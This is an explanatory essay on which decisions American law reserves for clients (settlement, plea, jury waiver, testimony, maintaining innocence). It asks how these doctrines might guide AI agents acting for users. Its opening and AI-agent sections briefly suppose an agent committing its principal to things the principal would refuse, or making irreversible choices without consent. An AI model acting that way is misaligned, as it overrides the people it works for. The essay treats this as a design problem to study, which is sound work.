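# Which AI agent decisions resemble a client's choices about settlement, plea and testimony

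## Which decisions lawyers must leave to clients, and why AI agents raise the question

American lawyers make most of the decisions in a case, such as which witnesses to call and which objections to raise, and the client usually has to accept the result. A few decisions belong to the client, including whether to settle a lawsuit, plead guilty or testify at their own trial, though the lawyer may advise on them as forcefully as seems right. Judges and scholars have long disagreed about what these decisions have in common.

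That disagreement now matters outside the courtroom because companies sell AI agents, software systems that act for a person or organisation by, for example, sending messages, buying things or changing files. If an agent asked its user before every step, it would save no work, but if it never asked, it could commit the user to things they would have refused. Lawyers have long faced the same problem, and their profession has written down an answer.

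The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, whether the agent is a human or an AI system. In a lawsuit, the client is the principal and the lawyer is the agent. A reserved decision is one the agent may not make for the principal. A tactical decision is about how to pursue the client's goal, and the lawyer may make it alone.

### The client's decisions

The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which take effect only when a state adopts them, often with changes. Its *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) compares the states' versions of Rule 1.2, which covers the decisions a lawyer must leave to the client. Under paragraph (a), a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about "the objectives of representation", must consult the client about the means, and may take whatever steps the job implicitly authorises.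 The client decides whether to settle. In a criminal case the client also decides, after consulting the lawyer, what plea to enter, whether to give up a jury and whether to testify.

A settlement ends a lawsuit by agreement. The person suing drops the claim, usually for money, and both sides give up the chance of a better result at trial. The lawyer can do all the bargaining, but only the client can accept the terms.

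A defendant who pleads guilty accepts conviction without a trial. Many guilty pleas follow a bargain with the prosecutor. *Allocation of Authority Between Lawyer & Client in Criminal Trial*, from New York Legal Ethics, quotes the bar association's separate standards for defence lawyers, which list accepting such a bargain as a distinct client decision. A defendant who goes to trial can waive the jury and let a judge alone decide on guilt, and can choose whether to testify. Testifying lets defendants tell their story but exposes them to cross-examination, in which the prosecutor may bring up earlier convictions.

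The U.S. Supreme Court has added to the decisions that belong to the client. It recognised a defendant's right to go without a lawyer in *Faretta v. California* (1975). In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), it listed the choice of whether to appeal with those about the plea, the jury and testimony. The Court held in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) that a defendant may insist on maintaining innocence even when the lawyer believes that admitting guilt offers the best chance of avoiding a death sentence.

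The list of decisions reserved for clients varies by state. Alaska's rule includes the decision to appeal, which the model text omits. New Hampshire's drafters removed the specific decisions altogether. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch explains in its notes to *Rule 1.2* that they did so because the listed decisions are "by no means exclusive" and the facts of a particular case will produce others that bind the lawyer equally.

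Before the Model Rules, the bar association had a Model Code of Professional Responsibility. Its Ethical Consideration 7-7 let lawyers decide alone only where the choice would neither affect the merits of the case nor substantially harm the client's rights. All other decisions belonged to the client, for example whether to settle, how to plead, whether to appeal, and whether to give up an affirmative defence, meaning a ground that defeats a claim even if the other side's facts are true, such as a missed deadline for suing. Taken literally, the test would give clients many decisions that lawyers now control, since dropping a witness can easily affect the merits.

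### The lawyer's decisions

Lawyers control more decisions than clients do, and not all of them are routine. Jerold Israel (1985) collected the rulings up to that time in *Counsel's Control over Defense Strategy*. According to the Supreme Court, the lawyer decides whether to ask the court to exclude evidence that the police obtained unconstitutionally, whether to challenge an indictment because of racial discrimination in choosing the grand jury, whether to object to a faulty jury instruction, and whether to insist that the defendant appear before the jury in ordinary clothes instead of prison clothes. The lawyer also chooses which arguments to raise on appeal. Lower courts added decisions about which witnesses to call, whether to ask to move a trial after hostile publicity, and whether to seek or accept postponements, including ones that give up a statutory right to trial within a fixed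 time.

Several of these involve constitutional rights, so importance alone does not determine which list a decision falls on. States also differ on how much a lawyer may concede. In Michigan and North Carolina, a lawyer who judges it wise may give up or not raise one of the client's rights or positions. New York allows this only when it does not prejudice the client's rights.

The comments to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015) deliberately leave open who decides when a client objects to a lawyer's tactics. Clients normally defer to lawyers on technical and tactical matters, and lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on harm to third persons. If they cannot resolve a disagreement by talking, the client can dismiss the lawyer or the lawyer can withdraw. A client can also authorise specific actions in advance, so that the lawyer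 need not ask each time. The lawyer can no longer safely rely on that permission once circumstances change materially, and the client can revoke it at any time.

### *Jones v. Barnes*

The best-known version of the list of decisions that belong to the client comes from a case the client lost. In 1976 four men robbed Richard Butts at knifepoint and beat him badly. Butts told a detective that he knew one of them as "Froggy", and the next day the detective arrested David Barnes, who went by that name. A jury convicted Barnes of robbery and assault, mainly on Butts's evidence.

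A New York court assigned Michael Melinger to represent Barnes on appeal, and Barnes sent him a list of claims to raise. Melinger rejected most of them, saying that they would not help to win a new trial and had no basis in the trial record. He listed seven points he was considering and invited Barnes's "reflections and suggestions". The record shows no reply. Melinger argued three of the seven points and also submitted a brief that Barnes had written himself. Barnes later filed two more briefs, which covered three of the remaining points, but the appeal failed.

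Barnes kept trying, and eventually argued that Melinger had represented him inadequately. By the time a federal appeals court ruled for him in 1981, at least 26 judges had considered his claims. The court relied on *Anders v. California* (1967), in which the Supreme Court had barred appointed lawyers from abandoning an appeal that had some arguable merit. It reasoned that if a lawyer may not abandon such an appeal, he also may not abandon an arguable issue within it that the client has asked him to raise.

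The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the nine justices, held that neither *Anders* nor any other decision let a client compel an appointed lawyer to press every arguable point. He thought a selective appeal was more likely to succeed, since appeal courts often gave each side as little as fifteen minutes to argue and limited the length of briefs. Generations of advocates had advised dropping the weaker arguments, and he quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning that "multiplying assignments of error will dilute and weaken a good case". He thought a rule that let clients choose the issues would damage the representation that the Constitution promised them.

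Burger listed the four reserved choices in one sentence of this opinion, only for contrast, citing an earlier opinion of his own and the bar association's standards. He gave no reason for reserving those four and no others.

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissented, starting from the Sixth Amendment's guarantee of "the Assistance of Counsel". In his view, a lawyer who assists helps a person make choices and does not make them for the person. Clients can have reasons that a lawyer focused on the best outcome will miss. A defendant may want to argue that he is innocent even though another strategy would be more likely to get the charges dismissed or the punishment reduced, or he may want to make a political point or protect someone else. Brennan wrote that the Constitution "does not require clients to be wise", though he agreed that a client who cares most about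 staying out of prison should take the lawyer's advice and raise two or three good arguments.

He also doubted that lawyers want what their clients want. A lawyer on a flat fee gains by finishing quickly, and most lawyers care what judges and prosecutors think of them. Overruling clients would make poor defendants even more suspicious of the lawyers the state picks for them.

Brennan accepted the lawyer's control of tactics during a trial, because a trial involves hundreds of decisions that someone must make in hours, minutes or seconds. Choosing the issues for an appeal is slower and leaves time to ask the client. The two opinions therefore disagree about a fairly narrow class of decisions, tactical ones that the client cares about and that can wait for an answer, and many of an AI agent's decisions fit that description.

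The ruling settled only what the Constitution requires, not how a good agent should behave. Burger noted that the bar association might well consider a practice desirable even if the Constitution does not require it. Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority on the result, thought that a lawyer should, as a matter of ethics, raise any arguable claim the client insists on. Three of the nine justices believed that the client should have decided which arguable claims to raise, but only two of them believed that the Constitution gave him that right.

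### When the principal says nothing

Reserving a decision for the principal can mean two things, which lead to different results only when the principal is silent. Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to look after a cleaning contract that comes up for renewal every June. Under a consent rule, the assistant may renew only after the manager has agreed. Under an objection rule, the assistant may renew unless the manager has said no. If the manager is on holiday and never opens the assistant's email about the renewal, the contract lapses under the consent rule and runs for another year under the objection rule.

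Criminal law has examples of both rules. A defendant's silence never amounts to a guilty plea, so the plea falls under a consent rule. *McCoy* concerned a concession of guilt, in which a lawyer tells the jury at trial that the client did the act, though the client has not pleaded guilty. The client in that case had protested repeatedly, and PBS reported in *Supreme Court says lawyer cannot override client's wish to maintain innocence* (2018) that the Court forbade conceding guilt over the defendant's express objection. The appeal arguments in *Jones* fall under neither rule, since Barnes's lawyer, Melinger, could have dropped them whatever Barnes said.

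| | Principal agrees | Principal is silent | Principal says no | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | Agent may act | Agent may not act | Agent may not act | Guilty plea |
| Objection rule | Agent may act | Agent may act | Agent may not act | Concession of guilt |
| Tactical decision | Agent may act | Agent may act | Agent may still act | Dropping an argument on appeal |

An objection rule protects only a principal who knows what is coming. The office manager who never heard about the renewal had no real chance to stop it. A consent rule protects people who are not paying attention, but it causes delay and adds the work of asking and recording the answer. Israel gave this work as one reason courts keep the client's list short. A trial judge can readily check that a defendant personally chose to plead guilty, but cannot stop the trial to check that the defendant agrees with everything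 the lawyer does or doesn't do.

### From lawyers to AI agents

Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, defines AI agents as systems with the technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Developers build these systems around a language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies. They connect the model to stored memory and other software so that it can also search the web, log in to an account or make a payment.

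Kolt describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which website to use, which deals to make and how to find customers. This raises the question of whether, when and how often the agent must ask for the user's consent along the way. Human agents also get vague instructions, and the law partly answers this question for them. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and sometimes must ask. But asking too often defeats the purpose of having an agent.

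This law does not apply directly to AI agents. The Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, but only "at present", and scholars still dispute the point. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) finds that computer scientists' idea of an agent only partly matches lawyers', although both fields worry about incomplete instructions.

When an AI agent does legal work, people already apply, almost unchanged, the list of decisions that lawyers must leave to clients. An article in the National Law Review advises law firms to keep AI agents out of final settlement negotiations and not to let them make the final decision on any strategy that would end a case. The list doesn't transfer directly to other kinds of work, since an AI agent that manages a company's purchasing will never enter a plea or waive a jury. A trial also has known stages and a judge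 who can question the defendant in open court, and an open-ended task on the internet has neither.

The reasons for leaving some decisions to lawyers apply even less well to AI agents. Burger relied on the superior ability of trained counsel, which one would have to establish for each AI system and each kind of task. Israel suspected that lawyers hold some of these decisions to spare them the professional embarrassment of pressing hopeless points on a client's orders, a concern with no obvious counterpart in software. Deven Desai (2026) recommends borrowing less from the law, using agency law to find the problems and then looking to software engineering for solutions instead of imposing rules made for humans.

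If decisions such as settlement belong to the client for an identifiable reason, the same reason might cover an AI agent's decision to sign a contract, make a public statement in its principal's name or abandon the goal that the principal set. One possible reason is that clients choose their own goals and speak for themselves, while lawyers choose the means. Another is that only the holder of a right can waive it, which means knowingly and deliberately giving it up. A third is that whoever will serve the sentence or pay the money should choose. A fourth is that a decision nobody can undo has to wait for the principal. Some judges and scholars doubt that any one principle produced the list of decisions reserved for clients, including Justice Antonin Scalia, who argued this in *Gonzalez v. United States* (2008).

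## The view that clients set their own goals and speak for themselves

Legal training gives lawyers no special insight into what their clients should want. Rule 1.2 reflects this by letting the client choose the objectives and the lawyer choose the means. One view builds on that division and holds that clients keep the decisions about their goals and about what they say publicly. The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to adopting this view in *McCoy v. Louisiana*.

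### Robert McCoy's trial

On 5 May 2008, someone shot dead Christine and Willie Young and Gregory Colston at the Youngs' home in Bossier City, Louisiana. They were the mother, stepfather and son of Robert McCoy's estranged wife. Police arrested McCoy in Idaho, and Louisiana charged him with three first-degree murders and sought the death penalty. McCoy insisted that he was out of state at the time and that corrupt police had killed the three when a drug deal went wrong.

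The evidence against McCoy was very strong. His mother-in-law screamed his first name during an emergency call, moments before a gunshot. Officers chased a man who matched his description and was driving his car. In the abandoned car they found the phone she had used and a receipt for the right type of ammunition. McCoy had the murder weapon when the police caught him.

McCoy's parents hired a lawyer, Larry English, who decided that only conceding guilt could save their son's life. In a death penalty case the jury decides on punishment as well as guilt, and English hoped that jurors who found him candid about guilt would listen to his plea for mercy at sentencing. He planned to say that McCoy had killed the three victims but lacked the intent that first-degree murder requires. English swore that he first told McCoy about this plan two weeks before trial, and that McCoy was furious and told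 him not to follow it. Two days before the trial, McCoy tried to dismiss him. The judge refused and told English that he had "to make the trial decision".

English then told the jury in his opening statement that McCoy had committed three murders. Out of the jury's hearing, McCoy protested that English was "selling [him] out", and the judge warned him against further outbursts. McCoy testified to his alibi, and English contradicted him again in his closing argument. The jury returned three death verdicts.

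### Whose objective counts

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, began with the word "Assistance" in the Sixth Amendment, as Brennan had in *Jones*. She left the management of the trial to the lawyer, including which arguments to make and which evidence to object to. But she held that the decision to maintain innocence belongs to the client, as do decisions about the plea, the jury, testimony and the appeal. She called these "choices about what the client's objectives in fact are". She thought English's aim of keeping McCoy alive was reasonable, but that McCoy was entitled to a different one.

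The remedy fits this reasoning. A convicted defendant who complains about a lawyer's mistakes must ordinarily show that they probably affected the result, but the Court did not require this of McCoy. Ginsburg reasoned that nobody can measure the effect on a jury of hearing a lawyer call his own client a killer, and that the wrong was complete as soon as the trial judge let McCoy's lawyer take over a decision that belonged to McCoy. If clients held these decisions only as protection against bad results, a client whose result would have been the same anyway would have no complaint. The Louisiana Supreme Court threw out the convictions in *State v. McCoy* in August 2018.

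The ruling depended on McCoy's protests. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), the Court had allowed a similar concession because the lawyer had explained the plan several times and the client had never responded.

### Why a client might choose the worse odds

Ginsburg gave two reasons why a client might reject the strategy most likely to save his life. He may want above all to avoid the disgrace of admitting that he killed members of his family. Or he may think life in prison is not worth living and prefer to risk execution for any hope of release.

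Invented numbers make these reasons easier to compare. Suppose freedom has a value of 1, execution has a value of 0, and life in prison has a value *v* between them, which varies from client to client. Suppose also that conceding the killings brings a 50% chance of a life sentence and contesting them brings a 1% chance of acquittal, with execution otherwise in both cases. Conceding is then worth 0.5*v* and contesting is worth 0.01, so a client who sets *v* below 0.02 should contest. To account for the disgrace, which the client suffers only if the lawyer concedes, subtract an amount *c* from the value of conceding. A client who sets *v* at 0.3 much prefers prison to death, but should still refuse the concession if *c* is above 0.14.

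A lawyer's experience helps in estimating the 50% and the 1%, but much less in estimating *v* and *c*, which are facts about the client. So the view can work with the lawyer as the authority on what will probably happen and the client as the authority on how much each result matters.

McCoy fits this awkwardly. He said that he hadn't committed the killings, not that he would rather die than admit them. According to Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, he also believed that his own lawyer and the trial judge had joined the plot against him. A client who expects the jury to accept his alibi may want what his lawyer wants and be wrong about the odds, in which case they disagree about means. Ginsburg avoided the difficulty by taking McCoy's stated objective at face value, since a court had found him competent to stand trial. Alito thought few defendants would rationally prefer the worse odds.

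In *The Myth of Autonomy Rights*, Kathryn Miller objects that the Court passed over significant evidence of McCoy's poor mental state and never asked whether English had advised him well. She also sets out the two philosophical traditions behind the Court's talk of autonomy. John Stuart Mill thought people generally get the best results when they choose for themselves. Immanuel Kant thought others must respect a rational person's choices whether or not the results are good. Ginsburg's remedy is closer to Kant's view. If an agent, human or AI, can predict very accurately what its principal would choose, Mill's argument gives it much less reason to ask, but Kant's argument is as strong as before.

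### The right to tell one's story

At oral argument in *McCoy*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that people can walk themselves into jail, or even into the gas chamber, but "they have a right to tell their story." That right is a separate reason for leaving decisions to clients, because a client can share the lawyer's goal and still want to say something that makes it harder to reach. A woman on trial for killing her father may want an acquittal and also want the jury to hear how he treated her, even though his treatment of her suggests a motive.

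On Kathryn Miller's reading, the Court treats six rights as personal partly because they shape the defence's story and who hears it, and partly because the defendant will bear the consequences. They are the rights to represent oneself, plead guilty, waive a jury, testify, forgo an appeal and maintain innocence at a capital trial (one that can end in a death sentence).

She thinks that the rights accomplish neither purpose for most defendants, who are poor. Sometimes other people effectively make the decision by pressuring the defendant, and sometimes only one option is realistic. Defendants who represent themselves from jail, for example, can't go out to meet witnesses, and their phone calls begin with a recorded warning that the jail is monitoring the call. This shows that people may have very little choice even when a decision is formally reserved for them, though it doesn't show that the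 Court had some other principle in mind.

The two reasons explain some of the client's decisions better than others. Testimony is the clearest case of telling one's story, but most defendants who testify do so as a means to acquittal. Waiving a jury is hard to describe as a goal, since a defendant who prefers a judge usually thinks the judge is more likely to acquit or will pass a lighter sentence. Kathryn Miller's point about the audience helps a little, though most people care about their audience because some audiences are easier to convince. The decision to appeal is the worst fit for the idea of speaking for oneself, since lawyers argue appeals from the trial record and the client usually says nothing.

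A guilty plea can be a means or an end. One defendant pleads guilty to get ten years instead of twenty, a calculation his lawyer can probably make better than he can. Another pleads guilty because he did it and wants to say so, or because he wants to spare the victim's family a trial. Settlements vary in the same way, since some people sue for money and others for a public finding that the defendant wronged them. A cash offer that satisfies the first group may be worthless to the second.

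If clients controlled decisions because they have a right to speak for themselves, they would also control some that lawyers now make. Alito's list of choices that lawyers may make alone includes the basic line of defence, the opening statement and the closing argument, which together make up most of the story that a jury hears. Even after *McCoy*, a lawyer need not tell the client's story. Ginsburg said that English could have concentrated on McCoy's mental state, as long as he didn't tell the jury that McCoy was the killer.

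The client therefore has a right to speak and a right that his lawyer not confess for him, but no right to a lawyer who argues his version of events. The Harvard Law Review comment *United States v. Rosemond* suggested that the Court could have ruled for McCoy without recognising a new right, because English's statements had in practice undone two choices that McCoy already controlled, his plea and his testimony. The Colorado Supreme Court had relied on the same two choices in *People v. Bergerud* (2010).

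### Conceding one element

Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, denied that English had conceded his client's guilt of the charged crime, first-degree murder. To prove that crime in Louisiana, a prosecutor must show both a killing and specific intent. English had admitted the killing but contested the intent. McCoy's new lawyer accepted that English could have disputed intent without mentioning the killing. Alito wrote that the whole violation therefore came down to English saying aloud what the jury would have inferred from his silence.

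Alito is right that the difference is negligible if McCoy's objective was an acquittal, but it matters much more if his objective was that nobody should confess on his behalf. So when the objective is only a verdict, the expressive reason supports the ruling better than the idea of objectives does.

Alito compared the new right to "a rare plant that blooms every decade or so". He argued that outside death penalty cases a jury usually decides only guilt, so a lawyer gains nothing by conceding it, and that clients who disagree with their lawyers tend to replace them in time. He expected the question of whether a lawyer may concede just one element without the client's agreement to come up more often. In his example, a defendant is charged with possessing a gun after a felony conviction. The prosecutor offers to accept a bare admission that the conviction exists, and will otherwise show the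 jury several convictions for violence. Alito asked whether the lawyer must contest the point because the client insists.

The federal appeals court in New York answered a version of this question in *United States v. Rosemond* (2020). James Rosemond's hip-hop management company was in a violent feud with a rival's music group. Lowell Fletcher and others from the group slapped Rosemond's fourteen-year-old son and threatened him with what looked like a gun. A man working for Rosemond later shot Fletcher dead, and prosecutors charged Rosemond with murder-for-hire. Rosemond told his lawyer, David Touger, to say only that he had paid to have Fletcher brought to him, because he considered paying for a shooting "immoral and shameful". Touger instead told the jury that Rosemond had paid for a shooting, but argued that the government had not proved he wanted Fletcher dead.

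The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, refused a new trial. He reasoned that both men wanted an acquittal and disagreed only about how to get one. Judge Denny Chin, writing for the appeals court, agreed that conceding one element while contesting the others is trial strategy. He read *McCoy* as covering only admissions of the crime charged.

The Harvard Law Review found this unsatisfying. Paying for the shooting was a serious felony under New York law, though prosecutors hadn't charged it, and Rosemond plainly took being innocent to include not having paid for it. Almost any trial decision is strategic on some level, so calling one strategic doesn't settle who should make it.

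The two rulings are consistent, because English told the jury that McCoy was guilty of second-degree murder, while Touger asked for an acquittal. But Ginsburg's point about disgrace applies to both clients. McCoy did not want his lawyer to call him the killer of his family, and Rosemond did not want his to say that he had paid for a shooting. The court could treat Touger's admission as a means only because it described Rosemond's objective as an acquittal and left out his wish to avoid the shame. Judges can move many decisions between the client's list and the lawyer's by choosing how broadly to describe the client's goal.

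The federal appeals court for the western states had gone further in *United States v. Read* (2019). Read, charged with assault, wanted to tell the jury that demons had possessed him. His lawyer argued insanity instead, although Read repeatedly objected. The court held that a lawyer may not impose an insanity defence on a client who refuses it. Read had not asked his lawyer to deny the assault, but the court thought he could reject the stigma of insanity and a defence that contradicted his belief in his own sanity.

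Colin Miller (2022), in *The Real McCoy*, describes courts as split on whether the right covers single elements of a crime, and on whether it protects a client whose lawyer never mentioned the plan. He argues that a lawyer must tell the client before admitting any element that carries public disgrace. This is less demanding than requiring consent, since the client need only hear the plan early enough to object.

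The proposal follows Ginsburg's reasoning closely and would leave dry facts to the lawyer, such as whether a robbed bank had federal deposit insurance. Alito's example of the earlier felony is harder. The conviction is disgraceful, but admitting it quietly keeps the worst details from the jury. Most clients would presumably agree once the lawyer spent a few minutes explaining this. People also differ about what is shameful. Chin doubted that Rosemond, who had a history of violence and was willing to admit to a kidnapping, really minded admitting that he had paid for a shooting. Chin was guessing, though, and Rosemond had told his lawyer the opposite before the verdict.

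### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

Alito's prediction that the right would rarely matter has not held up well. Justice Kyra Bolden wrote for all seven members of the Michigan Supreme Court in *People of the State of Michigan v Richard Edward Klungle* (2026). Klungle had lived with his grandmother in her house. When she died without a will, the house passed to her four children, but Klungle ignored an order to leave because he believed she had meant him to have it. Prosecutors charged him with trespass, a minor offence, and with two felony counts of resisting or obstructing the officers who removed him.

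Klungle's lawyer, Peter Lyons, opened by asking the jury to acquit on everything. Klungle testified that he did not feel he was trespassing. In closing, Lyons told the jury that the evidence did show a trespass. He hoped this concession would keep his credibility on the felony counts, but he hadn't told Klungle he would make it. The jury convicted on all three counts.

Bolden ordered a new trial on every charge. She held that the right to maintain innocence applies in all criminal cases, and that the lower courts were wrong to blame Klungle for never forbidding a concession he had not heard about. Lyons knew that his client claimed to be innocent, so he had to consult him before making the concession. If Klungle had then said nothing, Lyons could have gone ahead with it. Klungle did not need to protest in court, where the judge twice told him to keep quiet when he tried to speak. It did not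 matter that Klungle's claim to the house was legally weak.

The concession had also damaged the rest of the defence, since the resisting charges required a lawful arrest. Lyons was trading one charge for two others, which gave him a sensible reason to admit guilt in a case without a possible death sentence. Alito had found such a reason hard to imagine.

Bolden cited a 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court in Virginia, *United States v. Hashimi*, which also requires the lawyer to raise the subject. Alaska's appeals court applied *McCoy* more narrowly in *Phillips v. State* (2025). A lawyer had conceded one charge of sexual assault, and the court declined to overturn the convictions for assaults on three other victims.

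The Supreme Court has shown less interest in enforcing the right. On 15 October 2025 it refused to delay Mississippi's execution of Charles Ray Crawford, whom a jury had convicted of raping and murdering a student, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sotomayor Says Supreme Court Wrongly Allowed Man's Execution* (2025). Sotomayor (2025), dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that Crawford's lawyers conceded the killing even though they understood his objections. They also argued insanity against his wishes. She regarded *McCoy* as an application of older cases such as *Faretta*, which would let prisoners convicted before 2018 rely on it.

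Lower courts also disagree about what a concession is. In *Reply to the State's Brief in Opposition*, Pontier (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of her client Roman Flores, a Texas prisoner who had turned down a twenty-year plea offer and insisted on a trial. His trial lawyer told the jurors that if they believed a prosecution witness they "could convict" Flores of aggravated robbery. Pontier argues that under a Texas rule on shared responsibility this amounted to inviting a conviction for capital murder. The Texas courts treated the remark as hypothetical and found no concession.

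Pontier writes as an advocate, but the problem she describes is real. Giving clients a right to stop their lawyers from making one kind of statement gives lawyers a reason to find another statement with the same effect.

### Tactics that matter to a particular client

If clients have authority over their goals, it is hard to see where that authority stops, because a tactic can be part of a goal. Suppose the police illegally search a political activist's home and find evidence against him. The prosecutor offers a good plea deal but will withdraw it if the defence asks the court to exclude the evidence. The activist's lawyer wants to take the deal. The activist wants the hearing, because the officers would have to testify about what they did, and he would accept a longer sentence to make that happen. He can refuse the plea, but his lawyer decides whether to challenge the search. Similarly,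 another client may forbid any hard questioning of his daughter, who is a prosecution witness.

Klein (2019), in *McCoy v. Louisiana's Unintended Consequences*, predicted a similar expansion within death penalty cases. Klein argued that *McCoy* could be read as giving defendants control over strategy at the sentencing stage, which lawyers have traditionally controlled. It might even support a defendant who wants to withhold evidence favoring mercy.

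Defenders of the present list can reply that courts sort decisions by type, not by client. The defendant decides the plea even if he doesn't care about it, and the lawyer decides whether to challenge a search even if the client cares about nothing else. Lawyers and judges therefore know in advance which questions they must put to the client. Alito warned that the system would break down if lawyers needed approval for every important move, and Kaplan feared endless litigation after convictions. *Rosemond* also illustrates the problem with deciding client by client, since a convicted client has a strong incentive to claim that some tactic offended his deepest values.

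This explains why courts want a short, fixed list, but not why the list contains these decisions. If those decisions are listed because they usually involve people's goals, jury waiver is a weak candidate, and the choice of defence or the treatment of a relative on the witness stand looks stronger. Neither Burger in *Jones* nor Ginsburg in *McCoy* offered evidence of which decisions defendants care about most.

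Courts also do not sort decisions purely by type. Conceding guilt is a type of decision, but *McCoy* protects only clients who have made their objective known, and the result in *Klungle* depended on what one man had told his lawyer before trial. Judges in these cases asked what a particular client wanted, and they did not have to guess because he had said so in advance. The worry about invented grievances is therefore a reason to require an early, clear statement, but a poor reason to ignore one.

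The reply is strongest in the middle of a trial, when, as Brennan accepted in *Jones*, there is no time to ask the client. It is much weaker for the activist, who could explain months before the trial that he wants the officers on the stand, leaving his lawyer time to arrange it.

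## The view that only the client can give up a right

The activist who wants the officers on the stand could also object that the Constitution protects him, not his lawyer, from unreasonable searches. It seems odd, then, that the lawyer can give up that protection without asking him. On a second common view of the client's decisions, some rights are so personal that only the person who holds them can give them up, and only by knowingly choosing to. Hamilton (2022), in *The Right to Decide an Attorney Is Wrong*, explains the client's control over the plea, the jury, testimony and the appeal in this way. Each of these decisions requires waiving a constitutional right, so the lawyer must have the client's consent.

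On this view, a lawyer can't give up a client's right even when doing so would achieve what the client wants. If a defendant has told his lawyer that he wants the shortest possible sentence, and a guilty plea is plainly the way to get it, the lawyer still can't enter the plea for him.

### *Johnson v. Zerbst*

The standard definition of waiver comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Zerbst* (1938). In November 1934 the authorities in Charleston, South Carolina, arrested two Marines on leave, Johnson and Bridwell, for passing four counterfeit twenty-dollar notes. The men could not make bail and spent two months in jail. On 23 January 1935 they learned of the indictment, pleaded not guilty, told the court they had no lawyer but were ready for trial, and received sentences of four and a half years. By his own account, Bridwell spoke fifteen or twenty words to the jury, mainly to deny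 that he was a hoodlum.

Johnson later argued that he had not known he had a right to a lawyer. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, defined a waiver as ordinarily "an intentional relinquishment or abandonment of a known right or privilege". Whether Johnson had waived his right depended on his background, experience and conduct. Black told courts to presume that a defendant has not waived a fundamental right, and told trial judges to find out whether a defendant without a lawyer means to give up that right. He sent the case back for a lower court to decide what Johnson had understood. Johnson had to prove that he had not waived the right, because he was attacking a conviction that was already final.

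The ruling defines a waiver but does not explain who can make one. Justice Scalia pointed out in his separate opinion in *Gonzalez v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2008) that a defendant without a lawyer has nobody else who could waive the right for him.

### *Brookhart v. Janis*

In *Brookhart v. Janis* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a lawyer can waive a right for the client. James Brookhart faced forgery charges in Ohio and had agreed in writing to let a judge try him without a jury. His appointed lawyer then told the judge that the trial would be a "prima facie" case. In this unusual local practice, the prosecutor offered only enough evidence to support a conviction if nobody answered it, and the defence neither called witnesses nor cross-examined the prosecutor's. Ohio argued that the practice helped defendants who could not win but whose guilty plea would count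 against them in a later civil suit.

The judge remarked that a defendant in a prima facie case "in effect admits his guilt". Brookhart interrupted to say that he was in no way pleading guilty, that he had been in jail for months and could not stand it any longer, and that he wanted the court to try him. The judge told him to choose between a prima facie case and a complete trial, and the lawyer answered for him. The judge convicted Brookhart on evidence that included an alleged confession by another defendant who never appeared in court, and sentenced him to a total of three to sixty years.

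The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Black wrote that a lawyer cannot override a client's stated wish to plead not guilty by entering another plea, "whatever the label", that takes away the client's right to confront witnesses. The decision depended on how much Brookhart had lost, not on what the procedure was called.

Justice John Marshall Harlan was less sure. He thought a lawyer alone could decide whether to cross-examine a particular witness, even if the client disapproved. But he thought Brookhart's lawyer had given up so much of the trial that the result was almost a guilty plea, and so needed Brookhart's approval. Harlan could not tell from the transcript what Brookhart had understood when his lawyer answered the judge, and he wanted a hearing to find out.

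Brookhart had protested, so strictly speaking the case shows only that a lawyer may not override a client who objects. Scalia read it that narrowly, but courts have usually cited it for the broader principle that only the client can waive the right to plead not guilty, and that the waiver must be informed.

### *New York v. Hill*

The U.S. Supreme Court set the limits of this view in *New York v. Hill* (2000). Michael Hill was in prison in Ohio when New York sought to try him for murder and robbery. Under an interstate agreement, a prisoner who asks for a trial on another state's charges must get one within 180 days. The trial court found that 167 days had passed when the lawyers met to set a date. The prosecutor suggested 1 May, more than three months past the limit, and Hill's lawyer replied, "That will be fine, Your Honor." Hill later asked the court to dismiss the charges because the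 time had run out, and New York's highest court agreed with him.

The right was valuable, since a violation would have ended the murder prosecution for good. All nine justices still held that the lawyer had given it up, whether or not Hill had agreed. Scalia wrote that only the lawyer could judge whether delay would help the defence or whether the defence could be ready sooner, and that asking the defendant to approve every routine date would waste time. He also worried that defendants could accept a late date and then use it to escape trial. The lawyer had agreed only to a specific delay, and the Court did not say that he could have given up every time limit in advance.

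*Hill* states the rule that courts now use, which *Gonzalez* quotes in full. The right at stake determines whether the defendant must take part personally in waiving it, whether the court must follow a particular procedure, and how well informed the choice must be. *Hill* names the right to counsel (citing *Johnson*) and the right to plead not guilty (citing *Brookhart*) as rights that need the defendant's own informed waiver. It leaves scheduling and the general conduct of the trial to lawyers.

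### What a defendant gives up by pleading guilty

A defendant gives up more rights by pleading guilty than by any other decision in a criminal case. He gives up the trial, including the jury and the chance to question the prosecutor's witnesses, and his right to remain silent about the charge. Hamilton adds that the defendant also releases the prosecutor from having to prove the case and loses the right to appeal on the merits.

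A defendant who pleads guilty may also lose complaints about what happened before the plea. According to the encyclopedia entry *Waiver of Constitutional Rights*, three rulings in 1970 in effect made a guilty plea a waiver of nearly all constitutional procedural rights. Those rulings are hard to reconcile with *Johnson*, because a defendant can lose a complaint he never knew he had.

Courts check guilty pleas closely because so much depends on them. In *Boykin v. Alabama* (1969), a death penalty case, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to assume from a silent record that a defendant had knowingly chosen to plead guilty. A federal judge must address the defendant in person, explain the rights a trial would give him, and make sure the plea is voluntary.

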